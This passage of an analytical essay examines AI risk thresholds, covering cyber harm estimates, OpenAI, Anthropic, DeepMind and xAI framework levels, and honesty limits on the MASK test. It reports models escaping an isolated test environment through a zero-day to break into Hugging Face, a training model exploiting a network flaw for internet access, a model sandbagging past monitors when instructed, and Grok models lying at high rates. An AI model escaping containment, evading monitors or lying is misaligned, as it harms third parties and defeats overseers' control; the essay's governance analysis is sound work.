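| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |

Few of these inputs are measurements. Anterola and colleagues take the total harm without AI across the ten routes, $500 billion, from other researchers, whose 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten routes to fit that total, and they describe the attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors as their own illustrative assumptions.

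Other reasonable choices lead to very different estimates. The $12 billion counts only the extra attempts. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the ransom route would add $32 billion. But Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and get 8.4 per cent instead of 60. They acknowledge that the sevenfold gap is an open question. At 8.4 per cent, the extra attempts would add only $1.7 billion.

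Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with a reference line of $1 billion a year, taken from statutory definitions of catastrophic risk. Even if global cybercrime costs only $100 billion, public access adds $13.6 billion in harm, which exceeds that line. They treat this as their firmest result. They do not count the harm AI would prevent by helping defenders, but even if it prevented three quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, $30.7 billion would remain.

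But a $1 billion limit is little help in choosing a capability threshold. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm if the public could use it, almost all from phishing, common malware and other crimes that need less skill. The limit would rule out public access to that model too.

The figure also depends heavily on the baseline. Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI, but $18 billion compared with a world that already has the weaker model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that comparing each new model with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in counting the models that rivals are expected to release in the baseline, because each developer could then behave recklessly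 on the ground that the others will.

Anterola and colleagues place their lowest proposed threshold at the point where a model first completes the whole simulated attack, given a fixed amount of computing and a number of runs agreed in advance. They don't derive it from the dollar figures, and say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Formally, a model reaches the threshold when the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, so one complete run is always enough. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time would have a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

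### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues split a biological weapons attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the chances of completing each one to get the overall chance of success. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, and better planning advice could not raise it further.

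This is less reassuring if attackers have several ways to complete a difficult stage. If three independent methods each work 10 per cent of the time, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues think obtaining and delivering a pathogen may be like this, in which case multiplying single estimates would understate the risk. They also expect laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design to weaken the physical barriers over time.

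They don't give a number because no data exist to check one against. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare their estimates with breach reports and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical, so experts can refine their guesses but can't test them against real attacks.

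Many of the available tests measure knowledge and planning, and models have reached the top score on some of these. No single test covers every stage, is still difficult for current models and has been independently validated.

Anterola and colleagues specify what a threshold would require, without setting one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps with obtaining, preparing and delivering a pathogen, giving a range for each estimate. A computer would then simulate many cases using combinations of values drawn from those ranges. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in 10 per cent or more of the simulated cases. No such set of estimates exists yet.

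### Pairing a danger level with a safeguard level

A capability threshold specifies when a developer needs safeguards, but not how good they must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets thresholds in pairs. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by the share of attacks they stop. When a model reaches a risk threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold or pause development until it can.

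The two thresholds depend on the risk tolerance, which is the total risk that the developer has committed not to exceed. Any two of the three determine the other. If the tolerance is $1 billion of expected harm a year, and a model with a certain hacking score would cause $10 billion without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 90 per cent of the harm. If a model with a higher score would cause $100 billion, they must prevent 99 per cent. A developer whose best safeguards prevent 95 per cent can stay within the tolerance only up to the score at which a model would cause $20 billion of harm without safeguards.

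The required success level for safeguards must rise as models improve. If letting 1 per cent of jailbreaks through is acceptable for this year's model, it may be far too many for next year's. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities.

On Anterola and colleagues' figures, for example, to bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. That percentage could range from about 0.7 to 7, depending on the true cost of cybercrime. They present it as a target for auditors to check, and don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

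Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds to set the threshold for the risk indicator. The experts might judge, for example, which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, so that afterwards they only have to measure the indicators and look for unforeseen risks. But the indicator and safeguard thresholds both rely on the same risk model. If it underestimates the harm tenfold, a developer that meets a 90 per cent safeguard threshold should have aimed for 99 per cent.

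### Estimates that change with the evidence

Jackson and colleagues object that developers' cyber thresholds treat a model as risky above a line and safe below it. The thresholds also often rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI's first framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed that figure, for reasons Jackson and colleagues don't know.

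They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain facts, such as whether a model can automate an intrusion. Each link shows how the probability of one fact depends on another. These probabilities can come from test results, incident data or expert opinion, and new evidence about any fact changes the estimates for those connected to it.

A small invented network has two nodes. The first is whether a model can automate intrusions, which experts think is 20 per cent likely. The second is whether a major attack will happen this year. The experts put its chance at 30 per cent if the model has the ability and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so the overall chance is

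0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10 per cent

The model then passes a hacking test. Models with the ability pass this test 90 per cent of the time, and models without it pass 15 per cent of the time. The chance that the model has the ability rises to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 60 per cent

and the chance of a major attack rises to 20 per cent. If the limit were 15 per cent, the developer would have to act. Under a simple pass-or-fail threshold it would also have to act, but without knowing how much the result had changed the risk.

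However, if the experts had started at 5 per cent instead of 20, the same test result would have raised the estimated chance of an attack only to about 11 per cent, below the limit. The network still relies on guesses, but outsiders can see which guess determined the result and recalculate with a different one. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the approach on phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold.

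### Can such uncertain estimates bind anyone?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. A contributor to the public consultation that accompanied the experts' survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". For the ransom route, the added harm could be $1.7 billion or $32 billion, depending on the assumptions. A developer facing a limit of $10 billion could therefore choose the assumptions that allowed a release, and the calculation might make that convenient decision look scientific.

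The experts in the survey gave their second-highest score, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Their highest, 1.56, was for thresholds that outsiders can verify, and their lowest, −1.43, was for letting AI companies set thresholds alone. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder to manipulate the overall estimate, and having regulators check the results.

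Defenders of risk thresholds reply that developers still have to guess when they avoid numbers. Whenever a developer releases a model, it accepts some level of risk. Campos and colleagues point out that developers now set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. A developer that says its model gives attackers no "meaningful" help has still decided how much help would be meaningful. If it wrote down a figure, such as 1 per cent or 10 per cent, others could challenge it.

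Industry may be less willing to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents were almost exactly neutral on the idea (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). Only about 25 of those who completed the survey worked in the private sector, so the gap is suggestive at best.

The reply makes a good case for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for letting them decide a release. Even a very uncertain estimate can settle a decision if its whole range falls on one side of the limit. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, public access adds between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, well above the $1 billion limit, and access for vetted customers adds between $0.06 billion and $0.63 billion, below it. But these ranges cover only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime. If the release factors for vetted customers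 were too low by a factor of just over three, the central estimate for vetted access would also exceed the limit.

A binding rule would therefore need a range that covers every important input. It would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof when the limit falls inside that range, as would a halt based on a jailbreak test. A developer would have a reason to pay for better evidence if it bore that burden, but would otherwise benefit from keeping its estimates vague.

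## Warning and danger levels for AI capabilities

Estimates of harm are too uncertain to decide most releases, so developers have mainly committed to levels that describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

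### What each level triggers

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter to attackers | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
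| Main response | Tighter security during development, and safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI must have the safeguards for a Critical model in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical rating doesn't permanently rule out a release.

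These responses require more than a test score. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it chose beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a level. It runs them on versions of the model that almost never refuse, gives those versions the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

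This leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI also says it will choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which would be a success level, but the framework's main text gives no figures. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the company doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI has no formal warning level below High. Its first framework had "low" and "medium" levels, but the company dropped them in 2025 because they had played no part in its operations. It promises to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but doesn't specify how early that work should begin.

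Google DeepMind separates warning levels from danger levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the danger levels are "critical capability levels", and its early-warning tests have an "alert threshold". The company sets this threshold low enough that a model should not go from below it to a critical level between two rounds of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

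In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and the safety consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. Above the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. Of these schemes, this one most clearly sets out a separate response for the middle zone.

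Anthropic's CB-1 level covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 level covers help with novel ones, so the two roughly match OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A model can improve a great deal after passing CB-1 without reaching CB-2.

### Acting before the danger is certain

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combined tighter security for the model's weights with stronger filters meant to keep the model from helping with weapons. Anthropic applied these safeguards because it could no longer show, as it had for earlier models, that the model was below the capability threshold that required them, although it had not established that the model had reached that threshold.

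Anthropic had in effect put the burden of proof on itself, like a developer that must halt whenever a jailbreak test can't rule out a bad result. This had little downside because the safeguards affected a narrow range of requests and didn't stop the release. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic lost some engineering time and the model refused some legitimate questions from biologists.

OpenAI did much the same. In June 2025, it announced stronger biological safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that in December the company was assuming new models could be High before any had reached that threshold.

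In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which led to a dispute over what High required. A model that can break into computer systems might also get around the isolation and monitoring that constrain it. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself, for large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving these safeguards out. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

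Those three words appear in the framework, in a passage explaining why cyber ability is dangerous. The list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. In a separate table, OpenAI says a model at High or Critical in any category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. The critics' reading therefore seems closer to the text. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on a capability for which the framework sets no High or Critical level, so nobody could have known in advance when they would be required.

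Two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had similar cyber ability, but only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and released it with safeguards. Anthropic took the stronger precaution of keeping Mythos Preview from general release and giving it to selected organisations for defensive work, though releasing it to everyone would not have crossed any cyber level in its policy.

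Tests of whole attacks can't rank such models precisely. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs of the 32-step simulated attack, which is consistent with a true success rate from 26 to 88 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, only a model that failed all ten runs would have been clearly different. A capability threshold in the middle of that range could easily have put two equally dangerous models on opposite sides.

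In June 2026 Anthropic again acted without a firm finding. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but acknowledged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic added protections against the dangers covered by both thresholds. This looks sensible, but the CB-2 threshold had not triggered the protections against novel weapons.

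### Astra and the Critical level

An incident in July 2026 raised questions about the Critical level. During a cyber test, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated environment. They reached the internet through a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, in which case OpenAI should have halted their development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought they had reached it on a plain reading of its definition, but he saw room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and to "many" critical systems. The flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe, and one incident is little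 evidence about many systems.

The other route to Critical requires only that a model, given a broad goal, carry out a new strategy against hardened targets. Under that wording, the dispute would be about whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was hardened. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level. In August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

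That statement came in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, which was mainly about a new model, Astra. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but its early test results were so strong that OpenAI could not "rule out" the Critical level. The company tightened security around Astra and paused internal work on it that didn't meet the new controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

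The wider slowdown had begun earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed this pause and reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

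OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the finding. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. In work led by human experts, it also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

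The finding rests on expert judgement about this evidence, and there was no published score that would have settled the matter. Relying on judgement was probably unavoidable with a perfect benchmark result, which shows that a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure but not by how much. But it makes consistency hard to check. OpenAI apparently accepted evidence from a browser, an operating system and the 20-flaw test as sufficient for "many" critical systems, and it hasn't explained in similar detail why the unreleased model in the July attack fell short.

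Under the framework, a model at Critical triggers a halt until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards. By the time OpenAI found that Astra was at Critical, 25 days after its first warning, it had already decided that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. On a literal reading, the halt never came into force. OpenAI had slowed and partly paused the work during those 25 days, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this.

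The safeguards were in place before the firm finding, so the warning level arguably worked. But a developer that decides when to make the finding can always finish its safeguards first, or continue for months while it "cannot rule out" that its model has reached the danger level. A deadline after which an unresolved warning counts as Critical would help.

OpenAI's measure of success was also loose. *Path to Astra* doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds may be much lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and has further protections, such as classifiers that detect misuse.

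OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. If a future model did this unprompted, it could test below a capability threshold while actually exceeding it. The framework addresses this by using tests that overcome such behaviour or by assuming a cautious upper bound for the model's ability.

### The rewritten framework

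In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported. But it judged Astra by the April 2025 version, and on 1 September its post still linked to that version's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

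OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by late November 2026. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how the company's practices fit new laws and keeps the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The most recent posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page on 10 November did not include one.

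There is also some doubt about who will apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its published rules. It now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. A capability threshold lets work continue until someone finds that the model has crossed it, whereas a safety case requires the developer to justify continuing. That is a stronger rule if someone independent judges the argument,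 but perhaps a weaker one if the developer does.

The later pauses show the same shift away from capability levels. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). It also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model's actions, rather than a test result, triggered both the 11-day stop and the two-week pause in July.

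An incident provides strong evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. Both episodes exposed weak isolation, which the capability levels were not designed to measure. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which makes a promise to halt easier to keep.

### Levels between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 raises a problem with thresholds that describe a finished weapon. Nobody can ethically test the whole process of making one, so evaluators have to judge it from tests of individual steps.

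Evaluators need convincing evidence for every step to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Because some of the steps are impossible to test, a developer can always find such a step, even when acting in good faith.

Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and a model can help with all of them. A separate test for each step detects the model's ability 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the developer treats the model as dangerous only when all five tests are positive, it will recognise the danger only 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). Adding a sixth step to the analysis would lower this to 26 per cent, so analysing the danger in more detail would make the developer less likely to recognise it.

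The proposed remedy keeps CB-2 as a red line and adds warning levels below it, each tied to a bottleneck that developers can measure. For example, they could measure how much faster people complete a difficult laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's instructions. A developer would decide beforehand which results call for stronger filters, restricted access or more testing. Partial evidence would then lead to action, and the developer would have to justify not acting.

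In the five-step example, a warning that required three positive results would catch the dangerous model 94 per cent of the time. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an ability, a harmless model would set off this warning about once in 900 cases. A warning that required only one positive result would go off for 23 per cent of harmless models. These figures are too favourable, because errors in biology tests are probably related. For example, a set of questions that overstates a model's knowledge may distort several results at once.

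The difficult case is a model that can help with three steps but has no ability at the other two. It can't guide anyone through the whole process, yet it would set off the three-result warning 55 per cent of the time. That is appropriate if the warning triggers more testing and work on safeguards, but it's a false alarm if the warning triggers a halt, because the developer has then stopped work on a model that couldn't have helped anyone complete a weapon.

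Astra gives some idea of the drawbacks of strong precautions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits will also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. In biology, similar limits could block a vaccine researcher who needs much the same help as an attacker. A false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as profits.

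Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model without extra protection would do $10 billion of expected harm. A filter costing $20 million would prevent 90 per cent of that harm, so it is worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A halt costing $5 billion would prevent all the harm, but it is worth it only if that chance exceeds 50 per cent. The developer should act early in both cases, but it needs far more evidence for the halt than for the filter.

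There is therefore a good case for intermediate levels, as long as the lower ones trigger responses that are easy to carry out and reverse. OpenAI's old "low" and "medium" levels did not affect its work, and a warning level with no response attached would probably have no effect either. Too many warnings are also a problem, because staff who have seen a dozen harmless alarms may not take the next one seriously.

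Anthropic might answer that it protected Mythos 5 without an intermediate level, but that protection was voluntary. A written level would matter most when a developer is under pressure to release, because its discretion is least reliable then.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

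Part of Anthropic's explanation is that tests don't clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones. Developers may spend a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic had since Opus 4, and a pledge to stop at a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. This is a good reason to change how the pledge works, for instance by adding warning levels or putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't explain why a company should carry on when it knows its safeguards are inadequate.

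The argument against Anthropic pausing alone depends on what its competitors would do. Less careful developers would continue and might end up setting the pace for everyone. Suppose a rival's model is twice as risky per user as Anthropic's. If Anthropic withdrew its model, the total risk would rise if more than half of its users moved to the rival and fall if fewer did. Anthropic might also lose influence over safety research and regulation, which is harder to quantify.

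Critics reply that the exception removes most of the pledge. The leading developers are usually close together, so few ever have a significant lead, and each company judges for itself whether it has one. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none will stop. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024. Signatories promised to stop when risks can't be kept below the thresholds, with no exception for competition.

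As a safety measure, the new policy is clearly weaker than the old pledge when a developer has a dangerous model, poor safeguards and a rival close behind, which is the case the pledge was written for. Karnofsky had accepted from the start that early commitments might contain escape clauses of this kind. Anthropic's defenders can say that a promise is worth little if everyone expects the company to break it under pressure, and that an honest policy gives outsiders a better idea of what the company will do. That argument has some force as a defence of candour.

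OpenAI also has an escape clause, but a narrower one. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed this rule, standards could fall towards those of the least careful company, but the rule wouldn't justify any company going below them.

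The events of 2026 weaken the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision it says was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But these delays lasted only weeks, and a developer that needed a year to build adequate safeguards would face a much harder choice.

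In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor how a model behaves.

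One proposal is to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from having a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold.

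## Success and failure levels for safety work and model behaviour

Besides capability levels, developers have set levels for model behaviour and for progress on their safety work. Developers can aim for good results in both areas, so a success level makes as much sense as a serious-failure level. Most published commitments have only one of the two.

### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok chatbot, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model in its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025. The model had to lie on fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a public test of honesty, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote the restricted questions for its own use, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

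MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. A tester puts the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, asks it in a separate conversation what it believes, and compares the two answers. In an invented example, the model writes an advertisement for a vitamin company whose owner wants to claim that vitamin C cures colds. If the advertisement makes the claim, but the model consistently denies it when asked neutrally, the model has lied. The score is

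dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions

Honest mistakes and evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no settled belief. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent was therefore not necessarily honest in the other 51 per cent of cases.

xAI broke the framework's limit on dishonesty six days after publishing it. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model and doesn't mention the limit. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, because the training taught the model to answer every request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

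The explanation has some merit, since a weak model can do less damage with a lie, and Grok Code Fast 1 scored below Grok 4 on every dangerous capability that xAI measured. But the limit had no exception for coding models, and according to the model card, customers can use the model for ordinary chat. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. xAI could have exempted weak models when it wrote the rule, but it made the exception after seeing the score, which a limit set in advance is supposed to prevent.

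The later releases passed more often, though not always by much:

| Release | Date | Dishonesty rate | Below one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
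| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | Limit withdrawn |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | Limit withdrawn |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue. It suggests reducing the higher rate by turning on reasoning and adding instructions to be honest. xAI's framework didn't specify which mode had to pass, but if every mode had to, Grok 4 Fast was a second breach.

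Telling a model to be honest can be enough to change its score. *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post introducing the test, reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved their honesty by about 12 per cent. A developer can fairly include such an instruction in the test if every user's copy of the model also gets it, but if the rule doesn't specify the instructions, the developer can choose ones that make the model pass.

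### What a limit of one half can mean

MASK puts models in situations that push them to lie, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a model lies in half its conversations. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, the scenarios include professional communication, reporting statistics and requests for disinformation. The same models would have lied less often if the scenarios had put less pressure on them. A rate of 50 per cent therefore has no natural meaning here, as it would on a test of yes-or-no questions, where it is the score expected from guessing.

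The framework doesn't explain how xAI chose its dishonesty threshold. Under the approach of Campos and colleagues, a developer would first decide how much harm it was willing to risk, then derive a dishonesty rate from that. This would be very hard because the risk depends on what a model lies about as well as how often. A model that lies once in a thousand answers, about whether it has copied its own weights, is more dangerous than one that lies constantly in advertisements. A forum critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

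A limit of one half is easier to defend as a serious-failure level. A developer that refuses to release any model above it at least rules out the most dishonest ones. As a success level it is far too lax, because a model that lies on 49 per cent of the questions is not honest. xAI used the same number for both purposes, since its framework treats any rate below the limit as an acceptable risk.

Grok 4.1 shows the problem, because it passed xAI's limit on dishonesty despite being less honest, both with and without reasoning, than its predecessor, Grok 4, which had a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent. xAI wrote that its honesty training had reduced lying, which may be true compared with the same model before that training. The share of answers in which the model gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion rose from 7 per cent to 19 per cent with reasoning and 23 per cent without, but xAI had set no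 limit on this. If the success level for dishonesty on MASK had been, say, 20 per cent, Grok 4.1 would have fallen between the success and failure levels, and xAI could have released it but would have had to say what it was doing to improve.

The result was also too close to the limit of one half to show that the true rate was below it. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if they are a fair sample of such situations, a score of 49 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 52 per cent. If xAI had to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below the limit, the model could lie on at most 473 questions. By that standard, Grok 4.1 would have passed without reasoning and failed with it. The framework sets no such standard of proof, so xAI could treat 49 per cent as a pass.

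(Gallagher reports Grok 4.1's 49 per cent as an honesty rate. It is the dishonesty rate, and the honesty score on xAI's definition is 51 per cent.)

The limit on restricted questions is stricter and more clearly connected to harm, but it also has gaps. If the model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 14 wordings of a question has a better than even chance of getting an answer. The framework also doesn't say whether the limit covers attacks. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter, which screens questions before the model answers, missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions when people asked directly. When they added a prompt injection, it missed 20 per cent in biology and 12 per cent in chemistry.

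The model can still refuse a question that the filter lets through, so these miss rates do not measure the answer rate. The answer rate under attack could be below 5 per cent or well above it. A commitment that limits a quantity should require the developer to report it.

### How the limits disappeared

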